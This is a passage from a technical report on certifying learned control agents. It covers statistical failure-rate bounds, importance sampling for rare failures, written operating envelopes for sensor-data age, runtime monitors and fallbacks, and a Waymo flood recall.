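*CORE-RL* also bounds the mean reward from below, using Hoeffding's inequality:

true mean ≥ observed mean − (b − a) · √(ln(1/δ) / 2N)

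The guarantee requires the reward to lie between a and b. The published figures imply a range of 20,000, so an observed mean of 23.35 supports only the claim that the true mean is above −286. With noisy observations, the same policy failed its task in 69% to 81% of episodes, and its mean reward was between −0.8 and −1.6. All of these means are above −286, so the guarantee doesn't distinguish between the results.

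### Stopping when the result looks good

GS and colleagues suggest saving episodes by starting with a small test and adding more while a pass still looks possible. Recalculating the ordinary bound after each addition breaks its guarantee. Suppose a tester passes an agent after 45 episodes with no failures, after 77 with at most one, after 105 with at most two, or after 132 with at most three. Each result on its own supports a failure rate "below 5%" at 90% confidence. But an agent with a true failure rate of 5% gets four chances to pass, and will pass about 20% of the time.

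*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) identifies this mistake in much of the published work on statistical checking and shows that it invalidates the proofs. In the worst case, a tester who keeps sampling until an interval looks right will end with one that excludes the true value. The paper's remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold at once, however long the test runs. If the tester plans to check the results four times, a simpler remedy is to divide δ by four. Either way, the tester has to choose the rule before the first episode.

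### Estimating rare failures

A test of N runs without a failure gives little evidence about failures much rarer than one in N. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, ran a commercial truck planner 2,000 times while another vehicle cut in and random noise shifted its perceived position. None of the runs produced a collision, which supports a collision rate below about 1 in 670 at 95% confidence. Two guided searches then each found collisions within 300 runs. The results are consistent because a collision rate of 1 in 10,000 would usually produce no collisions in 2,000 random runs. Warner and colleagues describe the searches as importance sampling, but they didn't use them to estimate how often the planner fails.

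To obtain that estimate, importance sampling draws episodes from a distribution q in which failures are common, then weights each one by how much less or more likely it would be in service:

estimated failure rate = (1/N) · Σ w(τᵢ) · F(τᵢ), where w(τ) = p(τ)/q(τ)

Here τᵢ is everything random in episode i, F is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and p is the distribution of τᵢ in service. Suppose a car crashes only if three particular pictures in a row arrive late, and each picture is late 2% of the time, independently. The true crash rate is 0.02³, or 8 in a million, so a tester using ordinary sampling would need 125,000 episodes on average to see one crash. If the tester makes each picture late half the time, one episode in eight ends in a crash. Each crash gets a weight of (0.02/0.5)³ = 0.000064, and because only one episode in eight crashes, the average over all episodes is 0.000064/8,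 which is again 8 in a million. A few hundred episodes are enough for a good estimate.

That estimate is accurate only if p is. If late pictures come in bursts, as in the adaptive stress testing example, where half of all late pictures are followed by another, the true rate of three late pictures in a row is 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5%. The estimate from the same test episodes is then 625 times higher, and there is no way to tell from the simulation which p is right.

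The method also gives wrong estimates when q misses a way of failing. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) compares methods on a controlled pendulum that falls over about once in 50,000 episodes, to the left or to the right. With 50,000 episodes per estimate, ordinary sampling gave estimates that varied wildly. An established method that adapts q as it runs learned to push the pendulum only one way, and its estimates averaged about half the true rate. Those estimates varied very little between repeats, so a tester who judged them by their consistency would have trusted them. The paper's proposed method chooses disturbances according to the system's current state. It found both kinds of fall, and its estimates averaged within 4% of the true rate.

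If q makes a failure possible but much too rare, the weights make the estimate unreliable. Suppose a crash is 1,000 times less common under q than in service. Most tests will miss it and give an estimate that is too low, while the occasional test that includes it will give it a weight of 1,000 and produce an estimate that is far too high. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which estimates rare outputs of language models, warns that such weights can make the estimate collapse even when the test has produced many failures of other kinds.

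A defensive mixture limits the weights by drawing a share α of the episodes from a distribution aimed at failures and the rest from p. No weight can then exceed 1/(1 − α). Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, use such a mixture and derive an upper bound for it. Clopper–Pearson doesn't apply, because weighted results are no longer just zeros and ones. Their bound is

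Z̄ + √(2V · ln(2/δ) / N) + 7W · ln(2/δ) / (3(N − 1))

where Z̄ and V are the mean and variance of the weighted results and W is the largest possible weight. For a simulated drone with a true failure rate of about 1.37%, a million episodes gave a bound of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from ordinary sampling.

The gain is small, and for very rare failures this bound can be worse than the zero-failure rule. At 90% confidence its last term alone is at least 7/N, so showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 70,000 episodes even if everything else were ideal. Ordinary sampling would take 23,025 episodes with no failures. Importance sampling can give a good estimate of a rare failure rate with far fewer episodes than it needs to give a guaranteed limit.

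### Independent episodes from the right mix

All these bounds assume that episodes are independent. If a tester runs five episodes from each of nine saved starting points, and the starting point largely decides the outcome, the 45 episodes contain little more information than nine. Nine episodes without a failure show only that the failure rate is below 23%, at 90% confidence. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for industrial robots, runs many jobs in sequence without resetting the scene, so a part dropped in one job can spoil the next. It therefore recommends treating the whole run as the unit, or allowing for the dependence between jobs. In tests on real machines, episodes are also linked by factors such as a shared operator, a warm motor or one day's weather.

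The test episodes must also have the same mix of conditions that the agent will meet in use. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) formally assumes that test environments are drawn independently from the real-world distribution. Suppose an agent fails in 0.1% of trips on quiet roads and 4% in heavy traffic. If heavy traffic makes up 10% of the test but half of real use, the measured failure rate will be about 0.5%, while the true rate will be about 2%. Running more episodes with the same mix will narrow the confidence interval around 0.5% but won't correct the estimate.

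*CORE-RL* reports that changing the layout of the car's surroundings, with no delay or noise, raised the best policy's failure rate from 4.6% to 18.9% for changes labelled mild and 15.8% for those labelled hard. Each figure comes from 10,000 episodes and has a narrow margin of error, but none can be used to predict the others. A tester who is unsure how often each condition occurs in real use can bound the failure rate for each one separately, then recalculate the overall rate when better data arrive.

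### Statistical testing and formal verification

Formal verification seeks a proof rather than an estimate of the failure rate. Lee and colleagues, who developed adaptive stress testing, describe formal verification as building a mathematical model of the system and then proving, or checking exhaustively, that a safety property holds. A successful proof covers every case in the model, including those too rare to turn up in testing.

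| | Statistical testing | Formal verification |
|---|---|---|
| What the team needs | A simulator or the real system | A mathematical model and, for a neural network, usually its internals |
| What success establishes | The failure rate is below a limit, at a stated confidence, for the tested mix | The property holds in every case the model includes |
| What can undermine it | Dependent episodes, the wrong mix, an inaccurate simulator | A model that leaves out or misstates something |
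| What limits it | Very low rates need very many episodes | Large systems are too complex to check |

Sampling can't match a proof's coverage because, as Kueffner and colleagues point out, no finite number of samples can rule out an unseen event whose probability may be arbitrarily small. But proofs rarely cover a whole learned system. Engineers often simplify the model or verify only part of it, and when a theorem prover finds no proof, the claim may still be true or false. A buyer with black-box access, as in *CORE-RL*, usually can't obtain proofs that depend on the network's internals.

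Dietrich and colleagues use sampling to check a guarantee derived from a model. They start with a calculated set of speeds and distances from which a following car that brakes at 8 m/s² should always be able to stop. The calculation is correct for that car, but in a simulation where the car brakes at only 3 m/s², about 0.85% of the starting points in the set lead to a collision.

Timing assumptions need the same check. An engineer might prove that a small emergency-braking program prevents a collision whenever its distance reading is less than 200 ms old. The proof doesn't establish that the reading will be that fresh, so the team still has to use the timing log to estimate how often it won't be.

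## Turning test results into a written operating envelope

If an emergency-braking program is safe only while its distance reading is less than 200 ms old, someone has to write that limit down in a form that the vehicle can check. The operating envelope collects such limits. A team can write one in five steps:

1. Choose quantities that the system can measure while it runs.
2. Mark each tested condition as passed, failed or undecided.
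3. Decide what to assume about the conditions between the tested ones.
4. Subtract a margin from the boundary.
5. State the software, hardware, speeds and site for which the result is valid.

### Quantities the system can measure

The operating envelope has to set limits on quantities the car can measure on the road: its speed, the age of its latest picture and the time since that picture arrived. A limit of "1.5 m of position error" is useless in service, because the car can't measure that error and would correct it if it could. Testers can measure it in a simulator, which has both the car's true position and the agent's estimate.

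Under ISO 34503, the international standard for driving envelopes (*Road Vehicles*, 2023), developers must define each limit so that the vehicle can tell whether it is still within it. A general term also includes every specific condition that falls under it. If a vehicle can cope only with light rain, below 2.5 mm an hour, its envelope has to give that figure, because "rain" would include a cloudburst. Similarly, an envelope that requires only "a mobile network connection" would allow a connection with a two-second delay.

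An age limit does not detect a frozen camera whose timestamps are still fresh, so for that fault the envelope needs a limit on a second quantity, such as the disagreement between the camera and another sensor.

### From a grid of tests to a boundary

*CORE-RL* draws the envelope as a grid in which each cell is one tested condition. GS and colleagues applied this to their simulated car with small disturbances to its observations and commands, again with 10,000 episodes per cell and a limit of 5%. These are the upper bounds for their best policy:

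| Disturbance to commands | Observations undisturbed | Observation disturbance 0.03 | Observation disturbance 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.10%, fail | 4.92%, pass | 5.24%, fail |
| 0.03 | 5.31%, fail | 5.33%, fail | 5.08%, fail |
| 0.06 | 4.99%, pass | 5.08%, fail | 5.33%, fail |

Taken literally, this envelope consists of two separate cells and excludes the undisturbed car. Nobody could operate a vehicle on those terms, and there is no physical reason for the pattern. The observed failure rates range from 4.43% to 4.82%, and chance typically moves each one by about 0.2 percentage points. The car is probably about equally safe in all nine cells, with a failure rate close to the limit in each. Every cell would have passed if the buyer had set a limit of 6% beforehand, but raising the original limit after seeing the results would defeat the purpose of the test.

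The grid needs a third mark because a "fail" here means only that the test didn't show the failure rate to be below 5%. A cell that doesn't pass has clearly failed if even the lowest failure rate consistent with its results is above 5%, and is undecided otherwise. Both kinds of cell stay outside the envelope, but more runs may bring an undecided cell inside, while the agent has to improve before a failed cell can be included.

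The next decision concerns the gaps between cells. If an agent passes at delays of 50 ms and 100 ms, it will probably pass at 75 ms too, but the test results don't prove it. A pass at a long delay is not enough to cover all shorter ones, as the same car showed when it failed with no delay and passed with a delay of five steps. A cautious set of rules is:

- include an interval only if the agent passed at both ends;
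- with two factors, include a rectangle only if the agent passed at all four corners;
- include nothing beyond the last pass;
- run extra tests at the midpoints next to a failure.

The tester can avoid assuming anything about the gaps between tested delays by drawing the delay at random from the whole range in each episode. The confidence bound then applies to the average failure rate over that range, which can be low even if the agent always fails in a narrow part of it. For example, if the agent always crashes at delays between 80 and 81 ms and never at any other delay up to 100 ms, its average failure rate is only 1%.

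### Why the limit must name a statistic

"Latency under 100 ms" could describe very different systems. The table compares three, using an exponential distribution for the two whose delays vary.

| Meaning of "100 ms" | Mean delay | 99th percentile | Share of steps above 100 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum, with every step at the limit | 100 ms | 100 ms | 0% |
| 99th percentile | 22 ms | 100 ms | 1% |
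| Mean | 100 ms | 461 ms | 37% |

The highway agent that Su and colleagues tested was out of its lane in 0.01% of steps when every delay was 100 ms, and in 0.63% when delays varied around a mean of 100 ms. If a team tested only the constant delay and wrote "mean latency up to 100 ms", it would also permit the varying delays. Even "maximum 100 ms" goes slightly beyond the evidence, because neither series of tests used delays that varied but never exceeded 100 ms. The team would need to test that case as well.

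Weather limits are a good model for timing limits. The British specification PAS 1883, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020), requires wind to be given both as an average over a stated interval, preferably 2 to 10 minutes, and as a gust value, which is the peak of a three-second rolling average. For rain, it requires the interval and the area over which the intensity was measured, because the rain falling on the vehicle can be much heavier than the average. By contrast, Senczyszyn and colleagues give the delivery drone's wind limit as 4.5 m/s without specifying whether that is an average or a gust. A day that averages 4.5 m/s will have stronger gusts, and at 9 m/s the drone failed in almost half of its flights.

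A timing limit needs three figures:

- **a maximum age**, at which the fallback takes over;
- **a high percentile**, such as the age that 99% of steps must stay below in any 60 seconds;
- **the longest permitted gap** between new measurements.

If the envelope sets only a maximum, the agent could run just below it all day. A 99th-percentile limit alone would allow an agent that takes ten steps a second to have 360 late steps an hour, possibly all in one 36-second run. The gap limit is useful when timestamps are wrong, because the receiving computer can time the gap on its own clock.

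Testing cannot show that an input's age will never exceed the maximum, so the runtime monitor, the component that checks whether the agent is inside its envelope, must check the age against that limit during operation. Testers can compare the percentile with the timing log before release.

### Limits that depend on each other

Suppose that a car can tolerate 1.5 m of position error. The permitted age is then 1.5 m divided by the speed:

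| Speed | Permitted age |
|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 150 ms |
| 20 m/s | 75 ms |
| 30 m/s | 50 ms |

A team that varied one factor at a time might find that the car is safe at 30 m/s with fresh data and at 10 m/s with data 150 ms old, and then write two limits, "speed up to 30 m/s" and "age up to 150 ms". The car passed the tests behind both limits, but together they allow 30 m/s with data 150 ms old. That combination gives a position error of 4.5 m, three times what the car tolerates.

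The team could keep separate limits and make them safe by permitting only 50 ms at every speed. But this would stop a car travelling at 10 m/s with data 100 ms old, whose error is only 1 m. A joint limit avoids both problems:

speed × age ≤ 1.5 m

The vehicle's computer can check this rule as easily as two separate ones. But the 1.5 m figure is an assumption. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so a car may tolerate less error at 30 m/s than at 10 m/s. The team therefore has to test several points along the curve.

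ISO requires developers to state when one operating limit depends on another condition, and gives the example of a vehicle limited to 70 km/h in dry weather and 40 km/h in rain. Khastgir warns that a table of permitted conditions is easy to fill in but may miss these dependencies. A written rule can state that a vehicle may use motorways only in dry weather, which a table with "yes" beside both motorways and rain can't show.

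### Subtracting a margin

The confidence bound already allows for chance variation in the test runs. The margin covers possible clock mismatches, a simulator that may be too favourable, and the time the fallback needs to act after the monitor fires. If pictures stop arriving, the last one keeps ageing until the fallback takes effect, so a fallback that needs 50 ms has to start 50 ms before the boundary.

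Adding the worst case for each item gives a safe total but may be more cautious than necessary, since the worst cases rarely coincide. Engineers sometimes combine independent random errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives a smaller total. The team has to subtract the fallback's reaction time separately and in full, because it occurs every time.

### A sample entry

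The example entry below uses invented figures for a driverless tractor in a freight yard. The tractor's camera takes 30 pictures a second. Each braking command takes effect 60 ms after the camera takes the picture it is based on, and stays in effect for 33 ms until the next command replaces it. In normal operation, the current command is therefore based on a picture that is 60 to 93 ms old.

| Part of the entry | Illustrative content |
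|---|---|
| Condition | Age of the front-camera picture, from mid-exposure until the next command replaces the one based on it, at speeds up to 10 m/s |
| Limit | Never above 150 ms; at most 100 ms on 99% of steps in any 60 s; no more than 70 ms between new pictures |
| Evidence | 517 simulated runs in each of nine conditions: no failures with normal timing, at fixed ages from 100 to 225 ms, or with ages that varied in bursts up to 225 ms; failures at 250 ms. Also 40 runs on the real tractor at 225 ms, with no failures |
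| Margin | 75 ms: 5 ms for clock error, 20 ms for the difference between simulator and tractor, 50 ms for detection and braking |
| Monitor | The brake computer checks the picture's age every 10 ms, and times the gap between pictures on its own clock |
| Action on exit | The fallback controller brakes to a stop; the tractor restarts only after 60 s within all three limits |
| Valid for | One named software release; listed camera, computer and brake models; this yard, dry and in daylight |

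The tests used picture ages 25 ms apart, so the boundary lies between 225 and 250 ms. The team subtracts the 75 ms margin from the lower figure, which gives a limit of 150 ms. It could probably allow older pictures at lower speeds, but it tested only at 10 m/s, so it keeps the same limit for the whole speed range.

With nine conditions, 517 failure-free runs per condition are enough to claim, at 95% confidence overall, that every condition that passed has a failure rate below 1% per run. The 40 runs on the real tractor would support only a claim of "below 7.2%" on their own. However, they showed that the tractor stopped, on average, 0.2 m closer to a foam dummy than it did in simulation. At 10 m/s, the tractor covers 0.2 m in 20 ms, which is the basis for the second item in the margin.

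The three limits also have to be consistent with each other. If one picture is lost, the gap is 67 ms and the age reaches 127 ms, which the envelope allows on a few steps. If two are lost, the gap is 100 ms and the age reaches 160 ms, which exceeds both limits. The envelope deliberately limits both gap and age, because a wrong timestamp could hide excessive age but not the gap.

The last row matters as much as the numbers, because even a new dashboard can invalidate a timing limit, as the display programs in Huang and colleagues' van showed. Under ISO's rules, naming a zone such as a site includes everything inside it unless the envelope explicitly excludes it. If the yard has a steep ramp that nobody used in the tests, the site entry has to exclude the ramp.

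### Where timing fits in the driving standards

ISO 34503 and the 2020 version of PAS 1883 divide a driving envelope into the same three parts:

| Part | What it covers | What a timing entry would take from it |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Zones, roads, junctions, bridges and other fixed features | The site |
| Environmental conditions | Weather, airborne particles, light and connectivity | Delay on links to the outside |
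| Dynamic elements | Traffic and the vehicle itself | The vehicle's speed |

The specification therefore covers connectivity but barely covers timing. Khastgir divides connectivity into satellite positioning and communication with other vehicles or roadside equipment. The specification lists types of link, such as mobile networks and short-range radio. It calls latency "essential" for vehicles that depend on outside signals but doesn't list it as an attribute. A note suggests adding signal strength and interference, but these aren't substitutes for latency, since a strong signal can still deliver late data through a congested network.

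The age of a picture from the vehicle's own camera fits even less well, because it isn't a property of the surroundings. The natural place for it is ISO's optional annex on adding the vehicle's internal conditions to the envelope. ISO also lets developers add attributes, including ones measured in units of time, if they justify where they put them. Limits can have a duration too, such as heavy rain for up to two minutes. The format can therefore hold everything in the tractor's entry, but a developer who fills in only the listed attributes could produce an envelope that looks complete yet sets no limit on the age of sensor data.

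BSI, the British standards body, withdrew the 2020 specification in March 2025. Its replacement, BSI's *Operational design domain* (2025), is a guide to applying ISO 34503 and omits what that standard now covers. The scope in BSI's *PAS 1883 Operational design domain* includes detailed examples of how to describe wind and rain that vary over time and distance, which would be a useful model for describing delays.

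ISO's standard says that testing should cover operation inside the envelope, across its boundary and outside it, where the vehicle should, for example, refuse to start driving itself. For the tractor, this means runs at a steady 140 ms and runs in which the age climbs past 150 ms during braking. The standard doesn't provide test procedures for individual limits.

In its guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency separates the operating conditions of the whole system from those of the learned component, and asks developers to trace one to the other. This distinction helps with timing because the tractor's 150 ms limit applies to the whole loop. If computing takes 15 ms, the brakes take 40 ms and each command holds for 33 ms, the policy must receive pictures no more than 62 ms old. A supplier who sells only the policy can test and guarantee the 62 ms, but only the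 tractor's builder can guarantee the 150 ms. The guidance also describes a component's conditions by their distribution as well as their range, which in effect requires the limit to name a statistic.

### When the boundary comes from a simulator

The main objection to an envelope like this is that its limits may differ on the real machine. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that their drone's limits assume a faithful simulator, and GS and colleagues say that *CORE-RL* still needs testing in a real deployment. Small errors matter most where safety falls steeply. If the highway agent ran on a car with 50 ms of delay that the simulator left out, a 100 ms limit would allow a total of 150 ms, a delay at which the agent had begun to leave its lane.

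One way to check an envelope based on simulation is to repeat some of the tests near its boundary on hardware. Tian and colleagues reproduced most of their selected simulated failures on a real vehicle, but an envelope is dangerous when it includes a condition that passed in simulation and fails in reality. Most hardware runs should therefore be just inside the boundary.

A small number of such runs can expose a large error. If the real failure rate under some condition is 20%, 20 runs have a 99% chance of including at least one failure, but 20 runs can't confirm a failure rate below 1%. Comparing distances gives more information per run than counting crashes. If the stopping gap varies with a standard deviation of 0.4 m, 20 runs measure its average to within about 0.2 m, which is enough to show that the simulated brakes are too strong.

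Another reply is to calibrate the simulator by adjusting its delays, braking and sensor noise until it reproduces logs from the real machine. There is strong evidence that this is necessary, since a simulator that used Huang and colleagues' laboratory times would have passed three models that missed their deadline in the van. There is less evidence that calibration is sufficient. A simulator tuned on dry roads may still be wrong on wet ones, so the team should check it against real runs that were not used for tuning.

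The team can also correct the simulator's failure rate by running the same scenarios in simulation and on the real machine. Simulation lets the team learn more from a given number of hardware runs, but it doesn't replace them. Suppose the agent fails in 0.5% of 10,000 simulated episodes. In 200 matched pairs, it fails three times on the real machine and once in simulation, a difference of 1 percentage point. Adding that difference gives a corrected failure rate of 1.5%. But the correction is based on only four failures, so the true rate could easily be half or double that figure.

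Wider margins are the simplest response. The best evidence for them is Ingenuity's sixth flight, when the helicopter survived a timestamp error that its published simulations apparently didn't include. But a margin protects only against errors smaller than the margin. If a real camera sometimes freezes for two seconds and the simulated one never does, lowering the limit on data age by another 20 ms won't help.

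Hardware runs are the most valuable of these measures because they can reveal problems nobody thought to simulate, and they provide the figures for the calibration and the margin. In the tractor's entry, 20 ms of the margin is based on 40 real runs and would otherwise have been a guess.

### What a narrow envelope costs

Each margin makes the agent less useful. The drone's wind limit of 4.5 m/s is a gentle breeze on the Beaufort scale, so a delivery service that respected it would stop flying on many ordinary days.

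Tight timing limits also cause more interruptions. Suppose an agent takes ten steps a second and its delays follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 20 ms. The delay will exceed a 150 ms limit about 20 times an hour and a 100 ms limit about 240 times. In a freight yard, each stop wastes about a minute. On a motorway, an unexpected stop is dangerous, so past a certain point a narrower envelope makes the vehicle less safe.

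Making the agent itself more cautious has a drawback too. Su and colleagues point out that an agent that allowed for unpredictable delays by driving slowly and braking early would do so all the time, even when its data were fresh. A joint limit on speed and data age usually sacrifices less speed. Under the rule of 1.5 m, a car travelling at 30 m/s whose data become 75 ms old can return to the envelope by slowing to 20 m/s instead of stopping. The team has to allow for the time the car spends outside its limit while it slows. Reducing the delay at its source, for instance by closing the display programs in the van, increases the margin without reducing speed.

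ISO expects the envelope to grow or shrink as development continues. It makes sense to start narrow, because limits that are too tight will quickly fill the logs with unnecessary stops, and the team can then run more tests at the boundary and move it. With limits that are too loose, the vehicle will seem to work well until it meets a condition that the envelope should have excluded.

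## Enforcing the envelope while the agent runs

When the runtime monitor detects that the agent is outside its envelope, it switches control to a fallback, either a simpler controller or a safe stop. The monitor and the fallback may receive the same late or frozen data that put the agent in danger, so they need testing too.

### What each check can miss

A monitor needs several kinds of check, because each has a blind spot.

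| Check | What it catches | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Age check | Late data with correct timestamps | Old data with fresh timestamps |
| Heartbeat timer | A crashed program or a lost link | A program that is running but sends old data |
| Plausibility check | Frozen or drifting values | A freeze while nothing is changing, or an error that two sensors share |
| Degradation detector | Fog, glare, smoke or a dirty lens | Conditions unlike those its developers prepared it for |

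The age check has to cover every input and run on a timer. If the software checks the age only when a picture arrives, it will stop checking when the pictures stop.

A heartbeat is a short message that a program sends at regular intervals to show it is still running. If the message doesn't arrive in time, a timer triggers the fallback. The timer should run on a separate computer, because one on the agent's own computer stops when that computer hangs. The program should send its heartbeat only after completing a full cycle of work. Otherwise, the heartbeat may continue after image processing has stalled.

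The simplest plausibility check for a frozen value looks for exact repeats. Noise makes two genuine camera pictures almost certain to differ somewhere, so a single identical picture is suspicious. A glucose sensor that rounds to whole numbers can repeat a reading while working correctly, so the monitor has to compare the reading with something else. Suppose a monitor compares a car's speed sensor with a second sensor and allows them to differ by 1 m/s. If the first sensor freezes while the car is braking at 5 m/s², the monitor detects the freeze after 0.2 s. If the car is holding a steady speed, the monitor can't detect the freeze until the speed changes.

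Degraded sensing is harder to detect because the camera is working and its data are current, but the image shows little of the road. The monitor has to assess the image content, using signs such as low contrast, low confidence in the detected objects, or a radar detection of a vehicle where the camera detects nothing. Any such check will sometimes miss degraded images and sometimes flag good ones.

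False alarms limit how sensitive the checks can be. A monitor that runs every 10 ms makes 360,000 checks an hour, so with a false-alarm rate of one in a million per check, it would stop the vehicle needlessly about once every three hours. Engineers often require several failed checks in a row before the monitor stops the vehicle, which reduces false alarms but delays the response to real faults.

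### Fitting the response inside the margin

Whatever the monitor does, it has to finish before the agent reaches the boundary found in testing:

age limit + detection time + fallback time + allowance for errors ≤ tested boundary

For the freight-yard tractor, the limit is 150 ms, detection takes up to 10 ms, the brakes take 40 ms and the allowance for errors is 25 ms. These add up to 225 ms, which is the tested boundary.

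Suppose an engineer changes the monitor to fire only after three failed checks in a row, to reduce false alarms. Detection then takes up to 30 ms and the total rises to 245 ms, which is beyond the boundary. The agent and the written limit are unchanged, but the test evidence no longer covers the tractor. The team would have to lower the limit to 130 ms, only 3 ms above the age that a single lost picture produces.

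A freeze with fresh timestamps needs a separate time budget. After the last genuine picture, a repeat arrives every 33 ms, takes 5 ms to reach the computer and may wait 10 ms for the next check. The brakes take another 40 ms. If the monitor waits for four repeats, the old picture is 188 ms old by the time the system stops relying on it. Waiting for five raises this to 222 ms, which leaves too little time for the 25 ms allowance.

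Testers should therefore inject each fault at different points in the monitor's cycle, with the computer under its heaviest load, and measure the time from the start of the fault until the fallback takes effect. They should use the longest of these times in the budget.

For the tractor, the sum can end when the brakes engage, because straight-line braking doesn't need the picture. A fallback that keeps driving still needs the positions of the road and the other vehicles. If these come from the same late sensor, the data keep ageing after the switch.

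### A switch that traded one danger for another

Su and colleagues built a switch of this kind for their highway agent, which had started to leave its lane at delays between 0.10 and 0.20 s. If an observation arrives before a set time-out, the learned agent chooses the action. If not, a rule-based controller takes over, waits for the late observation and acts on it. The controller stays in charge for a minimum number of decisions before the agent can return.

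The team designed two rule-based controllers and tried each with time-outs of 0.1 and 0.2 s, giving four settings. It then used a mathematical model of the switch to find the random mix of the four that best balanced lane keeping, headway, time to collision and a penalty for using the fallback. The table compares this mix with the agent alone in simulation, again using the 10th percentile for time to collision.

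| Mean delay (s) | Time to collision, agent alone (s) | Time to collision, with switch (s) | Out of lane, agent alone | Out of lane, with switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 17.6 | 17.3 | 0.6% | 4.1% |
| 0.15 | 15.4 | 19.4 | 3.5% | 10.0% |
| 0.20 | 14.5 | 23.7 | 11.5% | 17.2% |
| 0.25 | 13.4 | 29.4 | 19.2% | 26.8% |
| 0.30 | 12.7 | 37.7 | 28.5% | 35.7% |

At a mean delay of 0.20 s, the switch increased the time to collision by 9.2 s but also increased the probability of being out of lane from 0.115 to 0.172. Su and colleagues attribute this to their rule-based controllers, which use only headway and time to collision.

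This looks like a bad trade. Without the switch, nine readings in ten were already above 14.5 s, which is ample time to brake. A car that spends a sixth of its time out of lane is dangerous however far it is from the vehicle in front. At a mean delay of 0.10 s, the switch made both measures worse, probably because it often replaced an agent that was still driving well. With exponentially distributed delays of that mean, 37% of observations would miss a 0.1 s time-out.

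Adjusting the switch wouldn't have solved the problem. At a mean delay of 0.20 s, the lowest modelled lane-departure probability for any combination of the four settings was 0.164, well above the agent's own 0.115. Changing the fallback controller shifted that probability by about 0.011, while changing the time-out before the switch from 0.1 to 0.2 s made almost no difference.

The fallback therefore needs the same stress tests as the agent, with the same delays, freezes and failure criteria, and its own degradation curve. It also needs tests that start from the states in which it will take over. A rule-based controller may hold its lane well from a calm start but fail when it takes over a car already drifting over the line.

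### Filters that allow for old data

A safety filter intervenes less than a switch does. It leaves the agent in control, checks each proposed action and replaces only the unsafe ones. But a filter that treats a late reading as current will approve actions that are no longer safe.

Suppose a car at v = 20 m/s follows a van at w = 10 m/s, and both can brake at b = 8 m/s². In the worst case, the van braked fully just after the sensor measured the gap g. If the filter lets the car continue at its present speed until the next check, the car can still stop in time only if

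g + w²/2b ≥ v(A + T) + v²/2b

Here A is the age of the reading and T is the time until the brakes would act if the filter intervened at the next check. The left side is the distance to the point where the van stops, and the right side is the distance the car needs.

With a measured gap of 28 m, the left side is 34.25 m. If T is 0.3 s and the filter treats the reading as current, the car needs 31 m, so the filter lets it continue. If the reading is actually 0.3 s old, the car needs 37 m and would hit the van. A filter that accounts for the reading's age would brake at once for any reading more than about 0.16 s old. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the set of safe-distance rules used earlier to judge whether a car was at fault, includes a response time in a similar sum.

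The car's own movement since the reading adds little uncertainty, because the filter can store the commands it has sent. Most of the uncertainty comes from other road users, and it grows as the data ages. The filter therefore intervenes more often as readings get older, until it can approve only braking. It also depends on correct timestamps, so the other checks are still needed.

### A filter tested under combined faults

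Worst-case sums work for simple motion. When the system is harder to describe, engineers can instead measure how wrong a prediction tends to be and leave a margin for that error. Beirami and Islam (2026) did this in *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* for a learned policy that controls the throttle of a simulated F-16 fighter.

Signal temporal logic is a formal language for requirements that involve time. The requirement here was that airspeed stay within 5% of its target for the last 10 s of a one-minute run. The filter also uses conformal prediction, which works as follows:

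1. Record flights under normal conditions and fit a simple model that predicts the airspeed one step (0.1 s) ahead.
2. Measure the model's errors on flights that were not used to fit it.
3. Choose an error size that covers a set share of them, here 70%, and draw an interval of that size around each new prediction.
4. During flight, look six steps ahead and work out the worst result for the requirement within the interval.
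5. Choose a throttle setting for which even that result is acceptable or, if there is none, the setting that comes closest.

The tests got harder in stages. The hardest stage combined a different aerodynamic model, limits on the throttle and how fast it could change, sensor noise, delayed commands and a jump in the target speed. Each result comes from 20 runs.

| Conditions | Required accuracy | Policy alone | With rate limiter | With conformal filter |
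|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5% for 10 s | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mild | 4% for 8 s | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Moderate | 3% for 6 s | 90% | 95% | 100% |
| Strong | 2% for 5 s | 60% | 75% | 95% |

The paper calls the middle method a rule-based temporal-logic shield, but the method only limits how quickly the throttle changes and never evaluates the requirement. Even so, the evidence that the conformal filter outperforms it is weak. The filter met the requirement in 19 of 20 strong-stage runs and the rate limiter in 15. If the two were equally good, a gap that large would occur by chance in nearly one comparison in five. The filter's improvement over the policy alone, which succeeded in 12 runs, is more convincing.

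The accuracy requirement became stricter as the faults worsened, which explains some of the fall to 60%. The effect of the delay also can't be separated from that of the other faults in these results. Because the filter's interval came from normal flights, its 70% coverage may not hold under stress. Beirami and Islam describe a way to widen the interval for moderate changes in conditions, but a team using it would have to show that the changes it expects are moderate enough.

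The filter had a drawback in normal conditions too, because it slowed the response to a change in target speed. The policy settled in 2.3 s alone, 4.7 s with the rate limiter and 6.3 s with the conformal filter. The simulation varied only airspeed and engine power and held everything else about the aircraft fixed, so it demonstrates the method but provides little evidence about the safety of a real aircraft.

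### Water that the car had detected

Vehicles on public roads have recently met conditions that their envelope or monitor didn't handle. On 20 April 2026, an empty taxi run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected water that might be impassable and drove on at reduced speed, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road-safety regulator. The flood swept a car away in San Antonio and Waymo suspended its service there, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*.

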